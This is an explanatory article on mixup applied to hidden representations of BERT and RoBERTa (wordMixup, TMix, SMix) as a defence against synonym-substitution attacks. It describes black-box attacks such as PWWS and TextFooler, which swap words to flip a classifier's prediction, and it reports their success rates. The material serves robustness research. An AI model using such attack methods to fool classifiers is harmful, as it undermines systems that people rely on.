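# Mixup on hidden representations as a way to make pretrained language models more robust

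## What are mixup and adversarial attacks on text?

Mixup is a technique for training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs or film reviews into classes. It picks two labelled examples at random, takes a weighted average of their inputs, averages their labels with the same weights, and trains the classifier on the result instead of the original examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *mixup* and tested it mostly on images, with some speech and tabular data.

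Researchers have since applied mixup to language models. Because words can't be averaged, researchers average the vectors that a model computes from them. Much of the interest is in robustness. Replacing a few words with synonyms is often enough to change the answer of a text classifier that scores above 90% on ordinary test texts, and mixup is one proposed remedy.

### From language model to classifier

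BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained encoders. An encoder turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text. "Pretrained" means that its developers first trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, so anyone who later builds a classifier can start from a network that already captures a good deal about language.

BERT, the language model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token then gets an embedding, a learned vector that adds together information about which token it is, its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller version, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, to the left and to the right, so the vector for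 "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The vectors that a layer computes for an input are its hidden representation of that input.

Every input starts with a marker written [CLS]. The marker corresponds to no word, so its vector can serve as a summary of the whole text, and Devlin and colleagues use only this vector from the last layer for classification. They warn that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is trained further on a task.

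This further training is called fine-tuning. In pretraining, BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to predict hidden tokens and to tell whether one segment followed another. To fine-tune it, a researcher adds an output layer with a row of weights for each class, converts the layer's scores into probabilities, and adjusts all 110 million parameters of the model on labelled examples. This takes little computation compared with pretraining, and Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data only three times for a standard set of language tasks.

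RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but improves its pretraining. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT's developers had stopped training too early. They trained for longer, in bigger batches, and on over 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16. They also dropped the task about consecutive segments and used a vocabulary of about 50,000 units. Fine-tuning works the same way as for BERT.

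The labels need a numerical form too. With two classes, a positive review gets the label (1, 0) and a negative one (0, 1). These are one-hot labels: a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Training then lowers the cross-entropy between the label y and the predicted probabilities p,

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ,

where k runs over the classes. With a one-hot label only the probability of the correct class counts. A model that gives it 90% incurs a loss of 0.11, and a model that gives it 10% incurs 2.30. As *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out, this loss is never negative, and over a training set it reaches zero only when every prediction equals its label. Ordinary training therefore rewards complete certainty on every example in the set.

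### Training on the points in between

Ordinary training, usually called empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Zhang and colleagues object that this checks a model only at a finite number of points. A large network can reduce the loss by memorising those examples, even when their labels are random, and training does not constrain its behaviour on inputs close to them.

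Data augmentation was already the standard answer. For a photograph, one adds mirrored or slightly rotated copies. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, class such methods as single-sample augmentation: they alter one example and keep its label. Somebody has to know which alterations are harmless, and that differs from field to field (a mirrored cat is a cat, a mirrored letter may be no letter at all). Mixup needs no such knowledge. From two examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) it makes a virtual example:

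x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both lines. Suppose λ is 0.25 and mixup blends a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 40 in the dog photograph, its blended brightness is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 40 = 80. Blending every pixel this way produces an image that looks like a dog with a faint cat laid over it. Its label is 25% cat and 75% dog, which is called a soft label.

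Soft labels make the loss higher for overconfident predictions on blended examples. Suppose a blend is 70% positive and 30% negative. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs exactly 70% and 30%, where it is 0.61 rather than zero. If the model output 99% positive, the loss would be 1.39. Near-certain predictions therefore incur a high loss except near the real examples, and the loss is lowest when the prediction changes evenly from one label to the other as the input moves from one example to the other. Zhang and colleagues describe this as encouraging the model to behave linearly between training examples. They argue that linearity is a sensible default because it is one of the simplest possible behaviours.

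Mixup enlarges the training set, and it can also change which model counts as the best one. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is either −1 or 1, and a quarter of the examples at −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at 1. A logistic model, whose predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve, can match both frequencies exactly, and ordinary training finds that curve. Mixing three parts of an example at 1 with one part of an example at −1 gives a blend at 0.5, whose label is on average 62.5% positive. That value lies on the straight line between the two frequencies, while the S-shaped curve passes slightly above the line and gives 63.4%. When the mixing weights are evenly spread, gaps like this make the best curve under mixup flatter than the one that fits the real data exactly. The difference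 is tiny in this example, and whether it helps or harms a large network is an empirical question.

Mixing the labels matters as much as mixing the inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared several variants, each at two regularisation strengths, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At the better strength for each variant, ordinary training had a test error of 5.18%. Averaging random pairs of images but giving each blend the label of the nearer original left the error almost unchanged at 5.17%, while averaging the labels as well reduced it to 4.24%. They also report that mixing only examples of the same class did not bring the benefits of full mixup.

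### Choosing the mixing weight

Zhang and colleagues draw a fresh λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) (1 − λ)^(α−1), so it is symmetric around one half, and the single number α sets its shape. When α is below 1 the density piles up at the two ends, and most blends are one real example with a trace of another. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely. Above 1 the weights gather around the middle. As α approaches 0 the blending disappears and ordinary training returns. The formula gives these figures for three values:

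| α | λ within 0.1 of either end | λ between 0.25 and 0.75 | Standard deviation of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 17% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 97% | 0.12 |

An α of 0.2 and an α of 8 thus give rather different methods. With 0.2, two in three blended examples are close to a real one, while with 8 the model hardly ever trains on a blend that resembles a real example.

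The best value of α depends on the task. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ordinary training, while large values led to underfitting, meaning that the model fitted even the training data poorly. In their longer training runs, α = 0.2 reduced the error of a ResNet-50 network from 23.6% to 22.1%. On CIFAR-10 they used α = 1. Large values worked well when many labels were wrong. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, ordinary training ended at 16.6% test error and mixup with α = 8 at 6.4%, presumably because interpolations that involve random labels are hard to memorise.

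In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried five values of mixup's α parameter, between 0.2 and 8, on text classifiers. They found no consistent pattern across datasets in which value worked best.

### Why words are different

Pixel values are quantities, so they can be averaged. A brightness of 80 lies between 40 and 200 and is itself a valid value, so an image made of such averages is still an image. Tokens can't be averaged this way, because no word is 70% "superb" and 30% "dull" in the way that a grey is 70% white and 30% black. Their vocabulary numbers only mark positions in a list. If "superb" were number 4,000 and "dull" number 2,000, number 3,000 could be an unrelated word such as "Tuesday".

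Embeddings are vectors, so they can be averaged, but the average of two embeddings almost never matches the embedding of an actual word. According to *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), methods for attacking image classifiers do not transfer directly to text because a shifted vector is hard to map back to a valid word. However, vectors may be enough for training a text classifier, since training does not have to produce text as an attack does. This is why mixup for language models works inside the network.

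### Fooling a classifier with synonyms

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. Changes to an image's pixels can be too faint to notice. A changed word is always visible, so a change to text counts as slight if it doesn't matter to a reader.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the cast is terrific" a 91% chance of being positive. Someone replaces "terrific" with "marvellous", and the chance drops to 38%. The classifier now labels the review negative, although no reader would think the new wording is less favourable.

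In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) say that a valid adversarial text should meet three requirements besides fooling the model. People should still assign it the same class, they should judge that it means the same as the original, and it should read as natural, grammatical language. Misspellings and deleted words tend to fail the last requirement, which is one reason to replace words with synonyms instead.

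Two automatic word-substitution attacks recur in this literature, PWWS (Ren et al.) and TextFooler (Jin et al.). Both are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker can submit texts to the model and see its predictions and confidence scores, but cannot access its parameters or gradients, the derivatives that measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Broadly, both attacks search for synonyms that move the prediction away from the correct class while preserving the text's meaning, and they stop when the predicted class changes. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, while TextFooler takes them from word vectors built for this purpose and checks that the altered text stays close in meaning to the original.

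It is not always clear that an altered text keeps its original meaning. In a film review from Ren and colleagues, "funny" becomes "laughable", and the prediction changes from positive to negative. "Laughable" is often an insult, so the new prediction is defensible. In another example, a news item about South Korea's allies and its uranium experiments, "nuclear" becomes "atomic", and the prediction changes from science and technology to world news. The meaning stays the same, but many readers would have chosen world news for the original too. Human checks exist but are small. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge altered versions of 100 sentences for each of two tasks.

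The number of possible alterations is very large. If ten words in a review each have four acceptable synonyms, the review has 5¹⁰ versions, or almost ten million. An attacker needs to find only one that fools the model. A defender who adds altered texts to the training set (adversarial data augmentation) can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and Si and colleagues give this limited coverage as a main reason for trying mixup.

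### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly once an attack has tried to change each of them. The word modification rate is the percentage of words that the attack replaced. Jin and colleagues report all three for BERT-base under TextFooler, on 1,000 test texts for each task:

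| Task | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News by topic (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

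On the full-length film reviews, the attack made the model misclassify about 85% of the texts it had originally classified correctly, by changing about 13 words in a review of average length. For the single sentences, changing about three words was enough.

Si and colleagues treat a higher modification rate as a sign of a more robust model, since the attack had to replace more words. This is reasonable up to a point, but the more words an attack replaces, the less likely the text is to keep its meaning. At a very high rate, the "successful" attacks may no longer be valid adversarial examples. After-attack accuracies are also hard to compare between papers. For BERT-base on IMDB under the same attack, Si and colleagues report 1.64% and Jin and colleagues report 13.6%, but Si and colleagues fine-tuned their own model and tested it on a different selection of 488 reviews.

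A more serious problem is the choice of adversarial texts. In static evaluation, the tester attacks one model, saves the altered texts that fool it, and uses this fixed set to test every other model. In targeted evaluation, the tester runs the attack afresh against each model. Static evaluation takes less computation, but Si and colleagues show that it can make a model look far more robust than it is. They ran TextFooler on a fine-tuned BERT, which reduced its accuracy on IMDB to 3.48%. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The new model scored 76.64% on the saved texts but 1.64% when attacked directly. It had no added defence, and did well on the saved texts only because they exploited quirks of the first model that it did not share. If a defence is tested only with static evaluation, its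 apparent benefit may therefore be no greater than that of changing the seed.

The same gap appears in the first robustness tests of mixup, which used images. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial ImageNet photographs with an attack that follows the gradient in ten small steps. When they built the photographs against one ordinary network and tested them on others, the error rate was 57.3% for a second ordinary network and 40.9% for a mixup network. When they attacked each network directly, the error rates were 99.9% for the ordinary network and 99.6% for the mixup network. Mixup helped against a weaker, single-step version of the direct attack, lowering the error rate from 90.7% to 75.2%.

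## How is a virtual example made from two texts?

Ordinary mixup averages the inputs. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) averaged the network's hidden representations instead. They tested their method on images, but it needs only vectors, so it also suits text. In *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) describe many later text methods as specialised versions of manifold mixup.

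### Averaging inside the network

Manifold Mixup works on batches, which are small groups of examples that pass through the network together before each update of its parameters. Each update takes five steps:

1. Pick a layer at random from a set of eligible layers. The set may include layer 0, the input.
2. Run two batches through the network as usual, up to that layer.
3. Draw a mixing weight λ, then average the two sets of hidden representations and, with the same λ, their labels.
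4. Run the remaining layers on the averaged representations.
5. Compute the loss against the averaged labels, and use its gradients to update every parameter, including those below the mixing layer.

If g is the part of the network below the chosen layer and f the part above it, the loss for one pair of examples is

loss = ℓ( f(λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(x′)), λy + (1 − λ)y′ ),

where ℓ is a loss function such as cross-entropy. When the input is the only eligible layer, g does nothing and the method is ordinary mixup.

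The fifth step turned out to be important. In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Verma and colleagues blocked the gradients at the mixing layer, so that a blend no longer changed the layers below it. This raised the test error from 2.95% to 4.33%, compared with 3.82% for averaging pixels and 4.83% for no mixing. When the gradients reach the lower layers, those layers can learn to produce vectors that are easier to average. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, training this way compresses the representations of each class into fewer directions.

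Verma and colleagues illustrate the benefit of averaging at the right level with computer-drawn images of the digits 1 and 7. The digits leaned at least 50 degrees to either side in the training images and at most 30 degrees in the test images. A network trained without mixing classified 63% of the test images correctly. Averaging pixels raised this to 66%, and averaging the factors from which the program drew the images, such as the angle, raised it to 99%. Averaging two pixel grids lays one leaning digit over another, while averaging two angles gives a single digit that leans less. The paper presents this as an idealised case. In practice the true factors are not available, and the hope is that some hidden layer comes close to them.

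### Word vectors and sentence vectors

The first versions of mixup for text used older kinds of network than BERT. *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* (Guo et al., 2019) used convolutional networks, which process short runs of words, and LSTMs, which process words one after another. Both turn a list of word embeddings into a single vector for the sentence, so two texts can be mixed at either the word embeddings or the sentence vector.

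The first method, wordMixup, averages the embeddings word by word. If Bₜ is the embedding of the t-th word in a sentence, the blend has

B̃ₜ = λBₜⁱ + (1 − λ)Bₜʲ

at each position t. The second method, senMixup, runs both sentences through the encoder and averages the two sentence vectors, just before the output layer.

Averaging word by word raises two difficulties that don't arise with images of equal size. Two sentences rarely have the same number of words, so wordMixup pads the shorter one with vectors of zeros. The words in the same position also don't correspond. With "The plot is thin" and "A terrific cast saves it", wordMixup averages "the" with "a", "plot" with "terrific", "is" with "cast" and "thin" with "saves". In the fifth position it averages a vector of zeros with "it", so with λ = 0.7 the result is the embedding of "it" multiplied by 0.3.

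SenMixup avoids both difficulties because its sentence vectors always have the same length and no word order, but its results were not clearly better than wordMixup's. Bayer and colleagues list improvements over a convolutional network on five classification tasks of 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points for wordMixup and 0.3 to 2.3 for senMixup. SenMixup was ahead on three tasks and wordMixup on two. Pairing unrelated words therefore seems to do less harm than one might expect.

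senMixup mixes the two sentence vectors just before the output layer. That layer computes its class scores as weighted sums, so the scores for a blend of two vectors are the same blend of their separate scores. Suppose a model gives a positive and a negative sentence equally strong and opposite scores. It must be 89% confident about each real sentence for its prediction on a 70/30 blend to match the label exactly, and 94% confident for a 90/10 blend. In this simple case, late mixing in effect limits the model's confidence. With earlier mixing, the layers in between also process the blend, and the effect is harder to work out.

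### TMix: every token, part of the way up

Chen, Yang and Yang (2020), in *MixText*, applied the idea to BERT-base under the name TMix. Its twelve layers first process the two texts separately. With W for the table of embeddings, gₗ for the l-th layer and m for the mixing layer, each text goes through

h₀ = Wx

hₗ = gₗ(hₗ₋₁) for l = 1, …, m.

At layer m, TMix averages the results, and the remaining layers process only the average:

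h̃ₘ = λhₘⁱ + (1 − λ)hₘʲ

h̃ₗ = gₗ(h̃ₗ₋₁) for l = m + 1, …, 12.

Here h is a table with one row of 768 numbers for each token, and Chen and colleagues average the two texts' tables row by row. After layer 12, they take the mean over all the rows instead of using the [CLS] vector. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units turns this mean into class probabilities. For each batch, they draw a new mixing layer m from the set {7, 9, 12}. If m is 12, the mixing happens after BERT's last layer.

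Chen and colleagues draw the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution and then replace it with max(λ, 1 − λ), so a draw of 0.2 becomes 0.8 and the first text always supplies at least half of the blend. They do this for MixText, the larger method for which they designed TMix. MixText also mixes in unlabelled texts, using the model's own predictions as their labels. It treats a blend as labelled or unlabelled data depending on its first text, on the grounds that most of the information comes from that text. Without the replacement, the second text would often supply more. If all the texts have labels and the pairs are random, the replacement does not change the average loss, because blending A with B at 0.2 is the same as blending B with A at 0.8.

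Chen and colleagues choose α according to the amount of data. With fewer than 100 labelled texts per class, they set it to 2 or 16, to make the blends as unlike the real texts as possible. With more than 200 per class, they set it to 0.2 or 0.4, so that most blends act as mild noise.

To support the idea that the average of two hidden representations can be meaningful, Chen and colleagues cite Bowman and others (2016), where a network that generates text from a vector produced sentences of mixed meaning from averaged vectors. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *GPT3Mix*, cite the same work to show that interpolating language this way is difficult, and suspect that the noise in such blends can outweigh the benefit. Their method has a large language model write the mixed text instead. However, a classifier never has to turn a blend back into words, so the text-generation example is weak evidence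 for either view.

### One blend by hand

Real hidden representations have hundreds of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the mixing layer gives the vector (2, 0) for a positive text and (0, 1) for a negative one, and λ is 0.7. The mixed vector is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3).

The labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) become the soft label (0.7, 0.3). If the rest of the network turns the mixed vector into the prediction (0.6, 0.4), it gives the positive class slightly too little probability.

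TMix measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the soft label ỹ and the prediction p:

KL = Σₖ ỹₖ log(ỹₖ / pₖ) = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022.

The KL divergence is the cross-entropy, 0.6325, minus the lowest value the cross-entropy can take for this label, 0.6109. The second number doesn't depend on the model, so both losses give the same gradients. The KL divergence is easier to interpret because it is zero when the prediction matches the soft label.

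For either loss, the gradient with respect to the two class scores is the prediction minus the label, here (−0.1, 0.1), so the update raises the positive score a little and lowers the negative one. With the hard label (1, 0), the gradient would be (−0.4, 0.4), four times as large. If the model had predicted 90% positive for the blend, the signs would flip and the update would lower the positive score. Below the mixing layer, 70% of the gradient goes back through the positive text and 30% through the negative one, the same proportions used to mix their vectors.

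### Padding and attention masks

TMix has the same problem with unequal lengths as wordMixup. Programs that run BERT on a batch of texts add filler tokens, called padding, until all the texts are equally long. Padding tokens get vectors too, and in each layer BERT updates a token's vector with a weighted average over the positions in the text, an operation called attention. To keep the padding out of this average, the program supplies an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which positions hold real tokens. The two texts in a blend each have their own mask, and the masks usually differ.

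Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* that TMix originally ran without an attention mask, so padding took part in the attention. Their own method, CAT, also averages the hidden representations of a text and a random partner, but it leaves the labels unmixed and searches for a small share of the partner that is enough to change the prediction. They tried using the original text's mask, using the partner's mask, and mixing after the last layer, where no more attention follows. They report that the original text's mask always worked best but give no figures for this comparison.

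Using the first text's mask has a drawback when the two texts differ in length. Suppose the first text has 20 tokens and its partner 200. The mask excludes the partner's last 180 positions from the upper layers, but TMix doesn't reduce the partner's share of the label. The upper layers still get some information about the partner's ending, because by layer 7 each of the partner's first 20 vectors already contains information from the whole text. If the first text is the longer one, its last 180 vectors are mixed with padding.

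The mask can also affect how useful an interpolation method appears. On the IMDB film reviews, CAT improved on BERT-base by 2.3, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points with 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 labelled reviews per class. When Wang and colleagues removed the mask, the improvements were 4.5, 2.9, 1.7 and 1.0 points. They think this is because the task is harder without the mask, which leaves more room for the method to help. But part of the gain may come from compensating for a flaw that the mask would have fixed.

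Mismatched word positions matter less for TMix than for wordMixup, at least when TMix mixes at layer 12. The next step after that layer is to take the mean over all positions, and averaging the two texts' rows before this step gives the same result as averaging the two texts' means. It therefore makes no difference which tokens are paired, provided that both means cover the same number of positions.

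### One vector per text: SMix and Mixup-Transformer

Texts of unequal length can be mixed more simply by combining only their [CLS] vectors, which stand for the whole input. Each text has one [CLS] vector, and it is always the same size. SMix, which Si and colleagues tested alongside TMix, averages the two vectors at one layer. The classifier can use the average directly if it is taken at the last layer. After mixing at a lower layer, the layers above still need vectors for the other tokens, so a programmer has to choose which text supplies them.

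In an experiment listed by Bayer and colleagues, Kumar and others interpolated BERT's [CLS] output to classify the intent behind users' requests. Accuracy rose by 8.4 and 7.9 points on two datasets with only a few examples per class. With the full training sets, the gains were 0.0 and 0.1 points.

Mixup-Transformer, by Sun and colleagues, likewise mixes after the last layer, and works with BERT-large. It starts mixing only in the second half of training, so that the network can learn good representations first. Bayer and colleagues report results that vary a good deal across eight language tasks. The largest gain was 2.7 points, in a correlation score for judging whether sentences are grammatical. Accuracy at recognising paraphrases rose by 1.7 points on one dataset and 0.4 on another, while accuracy on one test of whether one sentence follows from another did not change.

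The methods differ mainly in which vectors they average and where:

| Method | What it averages | Where | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| wordMixup | The embedding of every word | Input | Convolutional network or LSTM |
| senMixup | One vector per sentence | Last hidden layer | Convolutional network or LSTM |
| TMix | The vector of every token | Layer 7, 9 or 12 | BERT-base |
| SMix | The [CLS] vector | One layer | BERT or RoBERTa |
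| Mixup-Transformer | The output for the whole text | After the last layer | BERT-large |

### The procedure in code and its cost

Few lines of an ordinary training program have to change. This pseudocode follows TMix, with two additions. It takes the partners from a shuffled copy of the same batch, as Verma and colleagues do, and it uses the first text's attention mask, as Wang and colleagues recommend:

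```
for each batch of texts x with labels y:
    m  = random choice from {7, 9, 12}
    λ  = random draw from Beta(α, α)
    λ  = max(λ, 1 − λ)
    π  = random reordering of the batch

    h  = run layers 1 to m on the embeddings of x
    h̃  = λ · h + (1 − λ) · h[π]
    ỹ  = λ · y + (1 − λ) · y[π]

    h̃  = run layers m + 1 to 12 on h̃, with the mask of x
    p  = classifier(mean of h̃ over the tokens)
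    loss = KL(ỹ ‖ p)
    update all parameters with the gradients of the loss
```

All the examples in a batch share one layer and one λ. Verma and colleagues found that this performed as well as drawing a new layer and λ for each example.

Shuffling the batch to form pairs keeps the added computation small. Each text goes through the lower layers once and each blend goes through the upper layers once, so the network does the same amount of work as in ordinary training. For 8 texts of 256 tokens, the batch size and maximum length that Chen and colleagues used for TMix, the averaging takes about 3 million multiplications. The layers of BERT-base take more than 170 billion, because they use each of their roughly 85 million parameters once per token.

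Drawing the partners from a second batch would take more computation. To make one blend at layer 9, the program would run nine layers for each text and then three for the blend, or 21 in all instead of 12. The trained classifier needs no extra computation because it processes each text without mixing.

### Which layer to mix

Verma and colleagues pick from whichever layers are eligible. Chen and colleagues instead based their choice on earlier research into what the layers of BERT represent. That research found layers 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 the most informative. Layer 3 was best at predicting surface features such as the length of a sentence, for example, while layer 9 did well on tests of meaning. Chen and colleagues settled on 7, 9 and 12, which between them cover both syntax and meaning. They then compared several sets on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, with 10 labelled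 texts per class:

| Layers eligible for mixing | Test accuracy | Change from no mixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| 0, 1, 2 | 69.3% | −0.2 points |
| 3, 4 | 70.4% | +0.9 points |
| 6, 7, 9 | 71.9% | +2.4 points |
| 7, 9, 12 | 74.1% | +4.6 points |
| 6, 7, 9, 12 | 72.2% | +2.7 points |
| 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 | 71.6% | +2.1 points |

Mixing near the input did nothing, and mixing higher up helped. The finer differences in the table are less convincing. Adding layer 6 to the best set reduces accuracy by 1.9 points, from 74.1% to 72.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that layer 6 captures the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree, which is of little use for classifying news. However, the comparison used only 40 labelled texts, and the main results in *MixText* are averages of three runs. In similar experiments with very little data, Yoo and colleagues found that accuracy varied between repetitions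 with a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 8 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of three runs has a standard error of 2.9 points. If accuracy on AG News varies that much, chance could easily explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues provide a partly independent check. With CAT on questions from Yahoo! Answers, layers 8, 9 and 10 of BERT-base worked better than the rest. For three other models, they tried several combinations and kept the best, which was layers 6 to 8 of 12 for RoBERTa-base, 20 to 22 of 24 for BERT-large, and 17 to 19 of 24 for RoBERTa-large. These layers are all in the middle or upper part of the network, but their relative depth varies. For a new model, it would be sensible to start somewhat above the middle and test a few options on held-out data.

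The best place to mix is different for images. In Verma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network reached 95.3% accuracy without mixing and 96.7% when they mixed only the input. Mixing only after the second block of layers gave 95.2%, no better than no mixing. The best set, at 97.2%, combined the input with the outputs of the first two blocks. Mixing the input may work better for images because pixels, unlike words, can be averaged into a valid input. But it can help with text too. wordMixup improved its convolutional network, and Bayer and colleagues mention a study by Qu and others in which averaging the input embeddings of RoBERTa-base raised accuracy by 0.6 points on a large inference task.

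### How much TMix adds to accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared TMix with ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets, using 10, 200 or 2,500 labelled texts per class. DBpedia sorts texts by Wikipedia topic. Each cell gives the clean accuracy of plain BERT, then that of TMix:

| Dataset | 10 per class | 200 per class | 2,500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.5% → 74.1% | 87.5% → 88.1% | 90.8% → 91.0% |
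| DBpedia | 95.2% → 96.8% | 98.5% → 98.7% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 56.2% → 58.6% | 69.3% → 69.8% | 73.2% → 73.5% |
| IMDB | 67.5% → 69.3% | 86.9% → 87.4% | 89.8% → 90.3% |

The gains range from 1.6 to 4.6 points with 10 texts per class, but are at most half a point with 2,500. This is plausible for a method that works against overfitting, which is most severe when a large network sees only a few examples. Plain BERT's loss on held-out texts rose sharply after about ten passes through the data, while TMix's stayed lower and steadier. MixText scored much higher, 88.4% on AG News with 10 labels per class, but it also used 5,000 unlabelled texts per class, so its results don't measure the effect of mixing alone.

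TMix doesn't always help when training data is scarce. The survey by Bayer and colleagues includes results from Yoo and colleagues, who trained BERT-base on small samples of SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Compared with plain fine-tuning, TMix reduced accuracy from 57.1% to 56.9% with 0.1% of the training data, from 65.6% to 64.1% with 0.3%, and from 82.0% to 79.9% with 1%.

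The SST-2 losses are not firm evidence of harm. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations on these samples were between 3 and 8 points. If the runs with and without TMix were independent, the largest loss, 2.1 points, would have a standard error of about 1.3. The other datasets in the study also show no consistent benefit. Averaged over all seven, TMix gained 0.3 and 0.4 points on the two smaller samples and lost 0.8 on the largest. On the largest sample, it raised the score on one dataset, a question classification task, by 2.4 points, left one score unchanged and lowered five.

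The disagreement may partly reflect who ran the tests. Chen and colleagues proposed TMix, while Yoo and colleagues compared it with their own method, and researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully. Wang and colleagues also tested it against their own method, this time with an attention mask, and still found small gains. With 10 labelled examples per class, TMix improved on BERT-base by 1.2 points on Yahoo! Answers, 1.0 on IMDB and 1.2 on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests inference. With 1,000 per class, the differences were between −0.03 and 0.24 points. Where labels are very scarce, a gain of about one point therefore seems more realistic than the 4.6 points on AG News.

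## How does interpolation compare with changing the words?

The more familiar way to enlarge a set of training texts is to use a program that changes some words in a text, keeps the label and adds the edited copy to the set. Researchers call such methods discrete because the program either changes a word or leaves it alone.

### Editing words at random

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, combined four simple edits. Their example is a line from a film review, "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life":

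- Synonym replacement exchanges random words for synonyms from WordNet, so "sad" becomes "lamentable" and "back roads" becomes "backward road".
- Random insertion adds a synonym of one of the words at a random position. The word "funniness" turns up before "the back roads".
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words, which gives "on roads back the of life".
- Random deletion drops each word with a fixed probability and leaves "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life".

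A single setting controls the fraction of words changed in a sentence. At 0.1, which worked well for all four edits, a 20-word sentence has about two changes. Wei and Zou recommend making 16 edited copies of each sentence when there are 500 training sentences, and four when there are 5,000 or more. In their tests of convolutional and recurrent networks on five tasks, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training sentences and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets.

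Back-translation rewords the whole sentence by machine-translating it into another language, such as French, and then back into English. By contrast, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, only insert punctuation marks, which keeps every original word. They report better results than EDA on all five of their datasets.

All these methods assume that the old label still fits the edited text. Bayer and colleagues call the probability that it does "safety", and they give an example where random swap fails. Moving "not" to the second half of "I did not like the movie, but the popcorn was good" reverses the opinion of the film. Replacing words with their neighbours in a table of word vectors has a similar weakness, since "fantastic" and "horrible" occur in much the same contexts.

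Wei and Zou checked whether edited texts keep their labels. They trained a recurrent network on unedited texts, then plotted its vectors for test sentences and nine edited copies of each. The copies lay close to their originals, which they took as a sign that most labels still held. This is weak evidence, because a network insensitive to word order would place both versions of the popcorn sentence at almost the same point, although their labels differ.

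Wei and Zou expected pretrained models such as BERT to benefit little from editing the training text. Bayer and colleagues cite later work by Longpre and others that supports this, finding that many augmentation methods bring no gain because large pretrained models already give the same answer for the original and the edited text. Yet a word-substitution attack can reduce the same models' accuracy to nearly zero. BERT handles most random synonyms but fails on a few that an attacker can select, so a defender has reason to train on those.

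### Adding the texts that fool the model

Adversarial data augmentation (ADA) does this. Si and colleagues define it as follows. Let D_ori be the original training set of texts xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and let f_v be the victim model, an ordinary classifier that the attack will target. For a text that f_v classifies correctly, the attack looks for an altered version x′ᵢ with the same true label and a different prediction:

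f_v(x′ᵢ) ≠ f_v(xᵢ).

Each success goes into a second set, D_adv, with the original label yᵢ. The defender then trains a new model on both sets together:

D_ADA = D_ori ∪ D_adv.

The labels can be wrong if the attack's synonyms change the meaning of the text. If an attack turns "funny" into "laughable" in a positive review, ADA trains the new model to treat "laughable" as praise.

Finding adversarial texts takes a lot of computation. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler needed an average of 317 predictions from an undefended BERT for each AG News item and 488 for each IMDB review. Attacking 10,000 film reviews would therefore take nearly five million predictions before the new training starts. The defender also has to pick an attack in advance, and a real attacker may use a different one. Si and colleagues add that ADA often lowers clean accuracy,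 because adversarial texts differ systematically from ordinary ones.

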